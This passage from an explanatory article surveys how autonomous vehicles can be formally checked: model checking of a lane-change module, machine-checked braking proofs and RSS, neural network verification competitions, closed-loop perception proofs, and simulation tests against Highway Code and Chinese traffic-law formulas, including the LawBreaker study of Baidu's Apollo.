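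Their formula for rule 172 also shows how easily a translation can go wrong. As printed, it joins "the car enters the junction" to the duty to give way with "and" instead of "if", so it requires the car to be entering a junction at every moment. The error did not affect the results, because the 30 properties were separate formulas.

Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues had already used an agent of this kind in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017). They checked its plans for avoiding obstacles and, if a crash was unavoidable, for hitting the obstacle likely to do less damage. Their agent also moved on a simple grid, and they say they wanted to verify its plans rather than evaluate a real application.

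### Indicating right and moving left

The most persuasive result from model checking concerns the lane-change module of Zenuity, a Swedish developer of self-driving software. A strategic planner sent the module commands to change left, change right or do nothing. The module tracked the stages of the manoeuvre and passed commands to the path planner. An earlier project had found that, in some circumstances, the car could indicate right, check for traffic on the right and then move left.

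In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) checked the same module against a stricter requirement, that the car may change lane only to the side it has indicated. They translated the module's MATLAB code by hand into a state machine with 76 locations and 20 variables, and let the planner's request take any of its three values in every cycle. Combined with the requirement, the model had 1,522,117 reachable states. In less than a second, the checker found a counterexample, 43 events long, showing that the module could break the requirement.

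Many of those events are single steps in the code, so the sequence involves less driving than the number of events suggests. But a test driver could cover a great distance without producing it. The fault lies in the module's logic, so the result does not depend on good sensors or on other drivers' behaviour. A module without the fault could still steer the car into an occupied lane if the sensors had missed the vehicle there.

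A model made by hand may differ from the code, so checking it gives better evidence of faults than of their absence. When the checker finds a fault, engineers can replay the counterexample on the real software and see whether the fault occurs there too. They have no counterexample to replay if the checker finds nothing. If Selvaraj and colleagues had mistranslated the faulty lines, the model might have passed and the car would still have moved left.

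Program model checking avoids this weakness because it checks the code itself, but the program must be written in a suitable language and be small enough to check. Alves's agent consisted of about a page of plans. *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, a paper from an earlier stage of the same project, reports that some vehicles had around 150 million lines of software by 2016.

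### State explosion

The number of states grows very quickly with the size of a model, which computer scientists call state explosion. In the small junction example, each extra vehicle triples the number of combinations, so ten other vehicles would make 236,196 of them. Adding detail also increases the number quickly. With 100 possible positions and 20 possible speeds, a vehicle has 2,000 states, and three such vehicles have eight billion combinations. State explosion is why Alves and colleagues kept their grid small, and why tools such as the one used on the lane-change module can simplify parts of a model before they search it.

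A coarser description of the road also helps. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, published in March, divide a motorway into cells and add operators for space to temporal logic. "Front", "back", "left" and "right" refer to the neighbouring cells, and other operators give a position a name or jump to a named vehicle. A basic rule for following another car could be

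always, at *ego*: not front *other*,

which forbids the ego vehicle to be in the cell directly behind the other one.

Tulcan and colleagues tried three model-checking algorithms on following, crossing, overtaking and driving in convoy. Two of the algorithms save work by considering only the states that vehicles can reach and the moves they can make from each. As a rough illustration, three vehicles on a grid of 15 cells have 3,375 arrangements, so there are about 10³⁵ sequences of ten arrangements. If each vehicle has only four possible moves at each step, the number of sequences from a given start falls to about 10¹⁶. In the experiments, the savings grew exponentially.

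This work did not involve any car's software. The checker searches for movements that satisfy a formula, and engineers could use these movements as test cases or pass them to a more detailed planner. Most of the simplification comes from the grid, which hides details an examiner would care about. For example, one empty cell between two cars might be ample at 50 km/h but far too little at 130 km/h.

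### Proving facts about motion

Real cars change position and speed continuously, which a list of states can only approximate. Differential dynamic logic is designed for systems that mix decisions with continuous motion. A model in this logic is a short program in which the controller chooses an acceleration, the car moves for up to *T* seconds according to the equations of motion, and the cycle repeats any number of times. People can use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a statement holds at every moment of every possible run.

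Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, used this approach for a car that must stop at or before a critical position, such as a red light or the back of a queue. They divided the software into a planner, which requests an acceleration, and a small safety controller, which passes the request on if it is safe and otherwise brakes as hard as the car can. Only the safety controller needs a proof, so the planner can have any design, however complicated.

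The proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true at every step. Let *D* be the distance left to the critical position, *v* the speed and *b* the car's hardest braking. The invariant is

*D ≥ v²/(2b)*,

which means that the car still has room to stop. KeYmaera X requires three things of it:

1. The invariant is true at the start. Selvaraj and colleagues simply assume this, since no controller can save a car that is already too close.
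2. If the invariant is true when a cycle begins, it stays true during that cycle.
3. The invariant guarantees safety. At the critical position *D* is zero, so *v* must be zero as well.

Most of the work is in the second part. When the car brakes at *b*, the distance left shrinks by *v* metres per second. The stopping distance *v²/(2b)* shrinks at the same rate, so a car that has room to stop keeps it. When the controller passes on the planner's request, the car may speed up for a whole cycle first. The controller therefore does this only if

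*D ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)*,

where *a* is the greatest acceleration that the planner may request. (This is the RSS calculation for a front car that is already stationary.) Suppose that a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and that a cycle takes a tenth of a second. It needs 25 metres to stop, and the controller steps in when fewer than 27.5 metres are left.

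Because the letters can stand for any positive values, one proof covers every such car at every speed. Problems of this kind have been hard for automatic tools. In 2018, Roohi and colleagues considered nine such tools and found that none could express even the basic questions about RSS. People have to supply some of the ideas for a proof in KeYmaera X, and Selvaraj and colleagues found their invariants by hand.

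### A formula that almost worked

The controller above always allows for the greatest acceleration, even when the planner requests gentle braking, so it sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. Selvaraj and colleagues tried a less cautious version in which *a* is the acceleration the planner has requested. This version is unsafe if the car stops partway through a cycle.

In an example with a one-second cycle, which is unrealistically long but keeps the arithmetic easy, a car is moving at 2 m/s. Its hardest braking is 8 m/s², and the planner requests braking at 4 m/s². The car will stop after half a second and half a metre. The formula, however, treats the motion as continuing for the full second, as if the car then reversed to where it started, so it requires a distance of only 25 centimetres. With 30 centimetres left, the controller would approve the request and the car would overshoot by 20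 centimetres.

Selvaraj and colleagues corrected the formula by treating a stop within the cycle as a separate case, and proved the new version in KeYmaera X. They add that if their model had considered only the ends of full-length cycles, KeYmaera X would have proved the faulty formula safe. A reader told only that the formula was proved by machine could not tell which model the proof used.

They also proved that the corrected controller never intervenes earlier than the cautious one, or than a third design based on the braking the car would need. The proof covers every combination of parameters, which no set of simulations could do. This is useful because a car that often brakes hard for no visible reason is unpleasant to ride in.

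The proof assumes that the controller knows the car's position and speed exactly, that the car brakes as hard as requested without delay, and that it never rolls backwards. The most important assumption is that the car still has room to stop whenever the critical position changes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a child who runs out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, and the software could do everything that Selvaraj and colleagues proved and still hit her.

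### Two moving cars

Strauss and Mitsch used the same logic and the same prover for RSS, where the car in front is moving too. Their invariant is that the rear car, braking at *b_min*, would stop no farther along the road than the front car would, braking at *b_max*. They proved that cars which obey the RSS rules for speeding up and braking keep this true and never collide. They proved the same for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both have to brake.

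They also showed that if the cars start even slightly closer together than the formula requires, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision. Anyone who wants a shorter gap therefore has to change the assumptions about reaction and braking.

The theorem assumes that *b_min* is smaller than *b_max*, so it does not cover Koopman and colleagues' case of a car with excellent brakes behind a lorry with weak ones. It also assumes that speeds and positions are known exactly, and it covers only motion along the lane. Strauss and Mitsch deferred sideways motion to later work because their invariants don't easily extend to it and a car can switch from drifting left to drifting right without stopping.

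Their paper also shows why somebody should read the model as well as the theorem. According to the text, the front car may brake at up to *b_max* while the rear car is responding. The printed formula omits the minus sign, so the front car has to *accelerate* by at least that much. This is presumably a misprint, but a theorem prover would not flag such an error in a model, because the rear car can easily avoid hitting a front car that speeds away.

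### From the proved model to running code

RSS permits a range of actions. When the gap is safe, for example, the rear car may choose any acceleration between its hardest braking and its greatest acceleration, but a real controller has to pick one value. Strauss and Mitsch connect the two by refinement, a proof that the general model permits everything a particular program can do. The safety theorem then applies to that program too. Their example controller always picks the greatest acceleration while the gap is safe. That value is within the permitted range, so the controller needs no new proof about collisions.

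They then translate the controller into Python, an ordinary programming language, using rules that they have proved to preserve the program's meaning. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Rounding will hardly matter in a calculation with a gap of 79 metres, but a controller that acts exactly at the boundary has no margin for it. Strauss and Mitsch say that interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, could solve this problem.

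Refinement is also informative when it fails. One faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have started braking. No refinement proof is possible for it, and in simulation the rear car ran into the front one. A check derived from the proved model identified the wrong decision early enough that braking at that moment would have prevented the crash.

Refinement develops the code step by step from a proved model, while program model checking starts from the code itself. With either method, engineers no longer have to trust that somebody implemented the design correctly. Neither method addresses what Luckcuck calls the "reality gap", the difference between the designers' model of the world and the world in which the system operates. Both still rely on models of the road, the tyres and the other drivers.

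### Assumptions as requirements

Engineers can at least assign responsibility for the assumptions, as Selvaraj and colleagues do by turning each one into a requirement for another part of the car. The planner must keep its requests within the stated limits. The component that steers and brakes must carry out the safety controller's commands. The component that assesses the scene must report a critical position while the car can still stop for it.

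Selvaraj and colleagues consider a car that drives itself at up to 100 km/h. At top speed it needs 48 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², or 96 metres if a wet road limits its braking to 4 m/s². Its sensors must detect anything it has to stop for from farther away than that, or the car must drive more slowly. The assumption that the car never rolls backwards may also mean excluding steep, slippery roads from the ODD.

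A licensing authority could reasonably ask for this list, and evidence for each item, along with any proof. Braking limits are fairly easy to measure on a test track. The detection distance is much harder to establish, because it usually depends on a neural network recognising a pedestrian at 96 metres in the rain.

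## Can a neural network that drives be checked in the same way?

The proofs described so far concern rules and equations that people wrote. In current self-driving cars, neural networks turn camera images into a list of road users and their positions, and they often choose the path as well. Some developers train a single network to steer and brake directly from images. If engineers can't verify these neural networks, the formal part of a driving test will leave out much of what the car does.

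A trained network is an exact mathematical function, so a proof about it is possible in principle. But it contains no line such as "if there is a pedestrian, wait" for an engineer to check. Instead, training sets a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Verification tools therefore treat the network as a long calculation. They take a set of inputs, calculate limits on the outputs, and check whether those limits rule out dangerous outputs.

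### Bounding a very small network

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. In a common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose that a network with two neurons chooses how hard to brake, on some arbitrary scale, from the gap *g* to the car in front:

braking = max(0, 30 − *g*) + max(0, *g* − 20).

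For any gap between 20 and 30 metres the answer is 10, because whatever one neuron loses the other gains. An engineer who doesn't know this wants to prove that braking is always at least 5 in that range. The simplest method is to calculate the lowest and highest value of each neuron and add them up:

| Gap | 30 − *g* | *g* − 20 | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 m | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 |
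| 20 to 25 m | 5 to 10 | 0 to 5 | 5 to 15 |
| 25 to 30 m | 0 to 5 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 15 |

The first row's lower limit of 0 is too low to complete the proof. Braking could be that low only if the gap were 30 metres for one neuron and 20 metres for the other at the same time, which is impossible. Splitting the range at 25 metres reduces this error, so that both halves give at least 5, which completes the proof. Slices one metre wide would prove that braking is at least 9, but would take ten calculations.

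Better tools avoid some of the splitting by carrying formulas through the network instead of pairs of numbers. Here, adding 30 − *g* to *g* − 20 cancels the *g* and gives exactly 10. The result is exact because neither neuron's total is ever negative in this range. If a neuron's total could be either positive or negative, its graph would bend, and the tool would have to enclose the bend between two straight lines, which would loosen the limits.

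When the limits are too loose, the tool splits the problem automatically. It can divide the range of an input, as above, or treat a neuron's positive and negative totals as separate cases. It then calculates new limits for each part and splits again where necessary, a procedure known as branch and bound. Most tools also search for a counterexample, because one is enough to show that the network fails the check. If time runs out before the tool finds a proof or a counterexample, the question stays undecided.

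The number of cases to check can grow exponentially. Cutting every input range into ten slices makes ten parts for one input, 100,000 for five, and far too many to check for an image with thousands of pixels. Splitting 50 neurons into two cases each could produce about 10¹⁵ combinations. Good limits usually rule out most branches early, so tools do far better than this in practice, but some questions can still take days.

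### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This percentage is a poor guide to how much of a car's software the tools could handle, because the participants vote on which problem sets belong in the main track.

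These are the winner's results on some of the sets closest to driving:

| Network | Size | Question | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Is the advice on turning safe? | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | Does the label survive small changes to between one pixel and all of them? | 18 | 0 | 0 |
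| Small object detector (YOLO) | 52 × 52-pixel colour images | After small changes, does at least one box still mark the object? | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Does the sign's label survive small changes in brightness? | 0 | 36 | 9 |

All 18 questions about VGG16, the largest network in the competition, ended in a proof, but none of the questions about the traffic sign readers did, even though those networks are about a hundredth of its size. So size alone doesn't decide the outcome, which also depends on how large the permitted changes are, how the developers trained the network, and whether the property is true.

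Two of the three sign readers get more than 95% of German signs right, so an ordinary test would make them look competent. The counterexamples show that slight pixel changes can make such a network misread a sign. A solver searched for these worst cases, and random camera noise would seldom produce them. They matter more if someone might tamper with signs.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. One set of problems uses small photographs in ten categories, and ordinary networks label well over 90% of them correctly. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range labels 84% of the original photographs correctly, and a solver could prove 66% of them safe from such changes. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a similar network fall to 57% and 35%. A car that recognised only 57% of what it saw would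 be dangerous, even with proofs about its network.

The tools can also be wrong. On 200 questions about small transformers, a newer type of network, the winner found 123 proofs, while the tool in tenth place reported proofs for all 200. That tool gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, though it may have had a better method for these questions. The designers of this set warn that it may not expose faulty tools, because they had removed most questions with known counterexamples. In an extra track, the winner answered all 50 questions about an adaptive cruise control, refuting 16 properties and proving the rest. Two other tools refuted 17, so at least one property had both a "proof" and a "counterexample". The organisers penalised nobody. The conflict probably arose because the rules allow for rounding by accepting a counterexample that misses by up to 0.0001.

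A licensing authority would want more than a tool's unverified answer. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that can be checked. This seems increasingly important now that tools are quick to write. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions without a recorded error, and an AI coding agent did most of the work of building it over two months.

### Proving what the vehicle does

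Most of these questions concern one image at a time. An examiner cares more about where the vehicle ends up after hundreds of decisions, each of which changes what the camera sees next. Closed-loop verification means proving something about this whole cycle of seeing, deciding and moving.

The best-studied example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a generator, a second network trained to draw the runway as seen from any given position. The images are 8 × 16 pixels. The generator's inputs are the position, the heading and two numbers for other variation, such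 as which part of the dashed centre line is in view. Joining the two networks makes one network with four inputs instead of the original's 128.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated every steering angle the network might output and every cell the aircraft might reach next. They then followed these links from a set of starting cells until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. An aircraft that starts within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The method could not prove that an aircraft stays on the runway if it starts at some positions near the edge, pointing outwards.

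A closer parallel to a driving test is a car that must brake for a stationary vehicle ahead. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. When they calculated one control step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even those where the car was barely moving and almost 60 metres away.

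The reason is rounding. Each cell is 60 centimetres long, and each step lasts a twentieth of a second. A car moving at up to 0.3 m/s travels at most 1.5 centimetres in a step, but that may take it just over the edge of its cell, so the method marks the next cell as reachable. In the following step, it assumes the car could be anywhere in that next cell, including the far end. After about a hundred steps, or five seconds, the cells marked as reachable extend 60 metres and include the obstacle.

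Cai and colleagues reduced the error by joining two or three steps into one larger network and rounding only at the end. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, added several methods, of which the most productive also works backwards from the collision to find the states that could lead to it. In September 2026 they reported settling every cell:

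| Method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one step | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| Cai and colleagues, two steps | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Cai and colleagues, three steps | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, greyscale images | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The network brakes nearly as well as physics allows, despite the large number of unsafe cells. In over 3,000 of those cells, the simulated car is already too close and too fast for any driver to stop, even at the full braking deceleration of about 7.9 m/s².

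This is real progress, but on a small problem. The images are 32 × 32 pixels, the road contains one stationary obstacle, and the car only has to brake. The greyscale proof took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, or more than six weeks on a single one, and retraining the network would in general mean starting again. (Nearly all the undecided cells in the colour version are ones that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed.)

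More accurate networks can also be harder to verify. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues compared networks that estimate the distance to the obstacle. The one they used for their main result is off by 38 centimetres on average, while a much larger one based on attention, the mechanism behind transformers, is off by 17. In ten hours of computing, they proved 120 cells safe with the first and ten with the second. Cai and colleagues found a similar conflict when they made the car decide ten times a second instead of twenty. It drove slightly worse, but the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 7.4% because errors had fewer steps in which to build up. A developer who had to maximise the number of proved cells might end up with a worse car.

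Lane keeping is at a similar stage. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) studies a steering network on a simulated single-lane track, with images reduced to 80 × 64 grey pixels. In regular settings such as a marked lane or a runway, researchers can sometimes use geometry to calculate what the camera would see, without a trained generator. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that this approach struggles in less structured places, which would include most city streets. Few studies tackle camera images directly, according to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on verifying networks that locate points in images.

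### No formula for a pedestrian

Faster computers would help with all of this, but they would not supply the missing specification. To prove that a network detects pedestrians, an engineer must first define which images contain a pedestrian. No one knows how to write that definition as a formula over pixel values.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that defining a pedestrian by her parts defines one unspecifiable concept in terms of others, such as "leg", "torso" and "head". *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes building specifications from simulators, identifies a circularity: anyone who could extract the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without error would already have solved the problem the network is meant to solve.

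Researchers have found three ways to prove something anyway, and each changes the question.

**Small changes to known images.** A person labels a photograph, and the solver proves that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs only slightly from it. Most of the competition's image problems are of this kind. If a pedestrian in the photograph puts on a darker coat or takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than the proof allows, so the proof doesn't cover the new image, although any examiner would expect the car to see her just as well. If the network missed her in the original photograph, the proof may show only that it also misses her in the slightly different images.

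**Images from a generator.** Cai and colleagues observe that nobody can write down "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead", but that "all images this generator can produce for a car 5 metres ahead" is a precise set. *CAMUS* likewise proposes including the simulator in the proof, so that a pedestrian is defined as whatever the simulator draws as one. The guarantee then covers real scenes only as far as the generated images do. Katz and colleagues checked their generator by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest image it could produce. Akinwande and colleagues used a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The generator used in the complete greyscale proof scored 0.45 and their own colour generator scored 0.82, so the only finished proof uses the less accurate generator. Both scores measure similarity to images from a driving simulator, and no formal result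 connects either generator to a real camera.

The newer generator does have one advantage for licensing. It varies its images by changing physical quantities such as lighting, whereas the older one used random numbers with no physical meaning. Each quantity has a stated range, which an authority could compare with the ODD.

**An assumed limit on errors.** Engineers can assume that perception is accurate to within some margin and prove that the rest of the car can handle errors of that size. Suppose that a car needs 48 metres to stop, as in the earlier example of braking from 100 km/h on a dry road, and that its distance estimates are never more than 10% too long. When the estimate is 52.8 metres, the true distance could be as little as 48, so the car must start braking by then. The proof is easy, but it does not cover a pedestrian whom the network fails to detect at all.

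*VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit, suggests judging perception by its effect on the whole vehicle. In the braking example, the requirement is that the car stops in time, and a wrong distance estimate matters only if it causes a crash. This sensibly avoids defining a correct answer for every image, but a proof still requires knowing which images the camera might deliver.

### Proof for the planner, statistics for the eyes

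A learned planner is considerably easier to verify. If its inputs are distances and speeds, engineers can write requirements in those terms, such as that it must brake whenever the gap is below the RSS minimum. The aircraft collision avoidance networks in the competition are of this type, and the best tools proved or disproved every property they were given for them. If a planner is too large to verify, engineers can put a proved safety controller between it and the brakes, as Selvaraj and colleagues did, or check each plan as the car drives.

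Both safeguards rely on the perception network, so if it misses a cyclist, they will approve a path that hits her. Independent sensing systems, like those Mobileye's researchers proposed, would help more than another proof about the planner.

A single network that goes from images to steering is even harder to check, because it may have no output for quantities that requirements refer to, such as the distance to the car in front. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a similar network, developed by Audi, that takes camera images and computes the next point the car should head for. Because such networks can have millions of neurons, they restricted the proof to the layers near the output and trained an additional component to recognise from the network's internal values whether an image has a given property. This makes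 the problem manageable, but the meaning of the property now depends on another trained component, which can also be wrong. An authority that wanted formal evidence would have a good reason to insist that developers keep perception and planning separate, or at least make the network report what it has detected.

The remaining question is how often perception goes wrong, which has to be estimated statistically. If a network detects all of *n* randomly chosen pedestrians, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3 in *n*. Showing a miss rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 pedestrians without a miss. Thirty thousand frames of the same few people would not be enough, because a network that misses someone in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next.

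Statistics and proof can also be combined. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) does this for aircraft landing in simulation and for lane following both in simulation and with a physical vehicle. In the braking example, a proof would establish that the car stops in time whenever its distance estimates are within 10%, and tests would estimate how often they fall outside that margin. If the proof's other assumptions hold, the car can fail to stop in time only when an estimate is outside the margin, so the measured error rate also limits the risk of a crash. This is much more useful than either the proof or the tests alone, but it depends on testing under the conditions in which the car will drive. For example, tests with thirty thousand pedestrians in Arizona sunshine provide little evidence about how accurately the car would estimate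 the distance to a pedestrian in a dark coat on a wet evening in Manchester.

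## Can a car be examined in simulation against formal rules?

In a simulator, an examiner can test the driving software itself in thousands of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage on a road. Unlike much of static checking, simulation does not require a simplified model of the software, so it works however large or opaque the software is. But the examination covers only the situations the examiner runs. Labzhaniia and colleagues call this kind of scenario-based testing the dominant practice in industry.

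A simulated driving test can use formal rules in place of an examiner's mark sheet. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier simulation tests tended to check little more than whether the car arrived without hitting anything. A car that jumped every red light could pass if it happened to avoid a collision.

### How the search works

An examination of this kind runs in a loop:

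1. A person describes a type of scene, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, and lists what may vary: when she sets off, how fast she walks, whether it is raining.
2. A program picks values, and the simulator builds the scene.
3. The driving software drives the simulated car through it.
4. The program evaluates the formulas on the resulting trace.
5. It uses the results to choose the next scenes.

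Robustness matters most in the last step. Suppose the rule is that the car must always stay at least one metre from pedestrians, so that the robustness is the smallest distance minus one. Five runs might go like this (the figures are invented):

| Run | Pedestrian sets off after | Smallest distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 s | 9.0 m | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 s | 3.5 m | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.0 s | 6.0 m | 5.0 |
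| 4 | 6.5 s | 1.2 m | 0.2 |
| 5 | 6.6 s | 0.4 m | −0.6 |

The program chose the first three times at random. All three runs passed, so pass-or-fail results alone would not show which times to try next. Robustness shows that run 2 came closest to failure, so the program tries similar times and soon finds a violation.

The search has less information to guide it when a rule depends on a condition without a natural margin, such as "the light is red". Runs that miss the condition all score about the same, so the program picks new runs largely at random.

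### The Highway Code as database queries

*Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) takes its pass criteria from the British Highway Code. It translates the Code's rules into assertions, which are logical expressions that a program checks against a record of driving. A single rule may need five to ten assertions, because each distinct clause gets its own.

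Harper and colleagues first rephrase the clause as a question, then write logic that stays as close as possible to the question's wording, and finally have people review the result. Rule 163, for example, tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. Harper and colleagues ask whether the gap is shorter than a safe distance when the car starts to cross the centre line. The rule gives no figure, so they use the stopping distances from Rule 126. Their formula for these distances gives about 17 metres at 25 mph.

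Many assertions refer to a particular moment, like this crossing of the centre line. The condition may have to hold at that moment or for some time before it. For example, a car leaving a motorway must already have been indicating for five seconds. The condition may also concern what happens next, such as whether a car that indicates then takes the exit. Other assertions must hold throughout the drive.

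A database records the position of every vehicle at every time step of each drive. An extension for geographical data stores vehicles and lanes as shapes. The assertion then becomes a query in SQL, the standard database language. For Rule 163, the query finds the moments when the car's outline overlaps the centre line and compares the gap at those moments with the stopping distance. The same query could run on data from a real car.

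Rule 162 was harder because it tells drivers to make sure before overtaking that the road is "sufficiently clear ahead", which depends on every vehicle's speed and on how the driver overtakes. Harper and colleagues modelled pulling out, passing and cutting in, and calculated how far away an oncoming car must be for each of three styles. An aggressive overtake, with sharp steering and small clearances, needs 40 metres, and the nominal and relaxed styles need more.

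They tested this assertion in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a straight road in Bristol. A car passed a parked vehicle at 25 mph while an oncoming car approached at the same speed. The overtaking car always followed the same path, roughly in the nominal style, and only the oncoming car's starting position changed.

| What happened | Distance to oncoming car at the start | Relaxed standard | Nominal standard | Aggressive standard |
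|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe overtake | 76.4 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss, within 1 m | 58.3 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Head-on collision | 35.6 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The cars approach each other at about 22 m/s, so the safe overtake and the near miss differ by only 0.8 seconds. The nominal standard, which matches how the car drove, gives a sensible result every time. The aggressive standard passes a run in which two cars almost collided head-on, and the relaxed one fails a run in which nothing went wrong. An examiner outside the car may not know which style the software is designed to follow. Harper and colleagues mention that the examiner could assume the most cautious style, but the examiner will then fail some safe driving.

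These three runs show little beyond how the checking method works, because the car followed a preset path and used no self-driving software. In a second study, Harper and colleagues applied similar checks to a video of a human driver who pulled out to overtake when the road looked clear. A dip and a slight bend had hidden an oncoming car. The checks changed from pass to fail about six seconds into the manoeuvre, so a check made only at the start would have missed the danger.

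Rule 163 also tells drivers to glance into the blind spot if necessary, and not to assume that they can simply follow another overtaking vehicle. These clauses could not be checked, because an examiner would need the software to report what it observed and why it acted as it did. Harper and colleagues would also measure whether the car takes safe opportunities to overtake.

### LawBreaker

Sun and colleagues examined Apollo 5.0 and 6.0, real driving software that the Chinese company Baidu released in 2019 and 2020. They wrote Chinese traffic regulations in STL from the driver's point of view, using terms such as "the traffic light ahead" instead of the number of a light on a particular map, so the same formula works at any junction.

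The researchers found 60 relevant rules and could express 57 of them, but could test only 24. The main obstacle was the simulator, whose maps had no railway tracks and no traffic lights with arrows. They could not test any of the 12 rules for highways.

A law can often be broken in several ways, and Sun and colleagues wanted to find as many as possible. If a formula says "if A or B, then C", a car can violate it when A is true and C is not, or when B is true and C is not. Splitting the testable laws this way gave 82 possible violations. For each one, a genetic algorithm searched for a scene that produced it. The algorithm started with 20 random scenes, favoured those that came closest to a violation, and made 20 more by combining them and altering such things as positions, speeds and the weather. It repeated this process for 20 rounds.

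Apollo 6.0 broke 14 of the 24 laws, and version 5.0 broke 12 of those 14. Accidents happened in 173 scenes, 77 with the older version and 96 with the newer one. Sun and colleagues put the difference down to a deep learning model in version 6.0, which made it drive more aggressively. Apollo's failures included rushing through yellow lights, driving fast in heavy rain, and hitting a large turning vehicle because it misjudged the distance. Once it kept driving in loops because it failed to make a necessary lane change.

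The guided search helped only a little. Averaged over three types of scene and both versions of Apollo, it found 23 of the 82 possible violations per run, compared with 20 for the same number of purely random scenes. This may be partly because some conditions have no natural margin.

Some of the formulas are also questionable. Chinese law *allows* vehicles to pass on green, but the formula requires a car near the stop line to be moving almost at once unless somebody else has priority. Like the Warwick version of the fog-light rule, it turns a permission into a duty. Apollo "violated" this article when it waited at a green light behind a stationary vehicle instead of overtaking it. The formula for yellow lights, as printed, requires a car within 3.5 metres of the line to stop within three time steps, whatever its speed, but a car braking at 7 m/s² from 40 km/h needs almost nine metres. The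 count of 14 "broken laws" therefore means that 14 formulas were violated, and some of the violations may have been reasonable driving. The accidents are more convincing evidence because recognising a collision doesn't require a formula.

Later researchers have reused these formulas. *ROMAN* (2026) gives a law more weight if breaking it is more serious, as with running a red light, for which a Chinese driver gets six penalty points. This is a sensible step towards grading faults as an examiner does. But its example, taken from LawBreaker, is a rule that permits right turns on red if nobody is in the way, and the formula again requires the car to go. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) adds a language model to the evolutionary search.

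### How realistic is the examination?

Apollo's perception software was still under development, so Sun and colleagues followed Baidu's advice and gave the planner the true positions of everything around it. Their tests therefore did not cover perception. Delays between the simulator and the driving software could cause failures that would never happen on a road. They reproduced every failure at least three times but admit that they cannot rule out the simulator as the cause. The search could put obstacles anywhere, so some scenes were odd, such as one with a meteorite on a pedestrian crossing.

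A Chinese competition described in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoided part of this problem by testing real vehicles on real roads with virtual traffic. Twenty self-driving systems from research institutions took part in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. A monitor in the boot received the movements of the car and the virtual road users and checked them against requirements derived from traffic law. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly, for example to emergency vehicles or to pedestrians on marked crossings. The tyres, brakes and steering were real, so the results are much better evidence about the vehicle than a simulation alone. But because the pedestrians were virtual, the test can't show how well the cameras would detect real ones.

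### Recognising a scenario in a log

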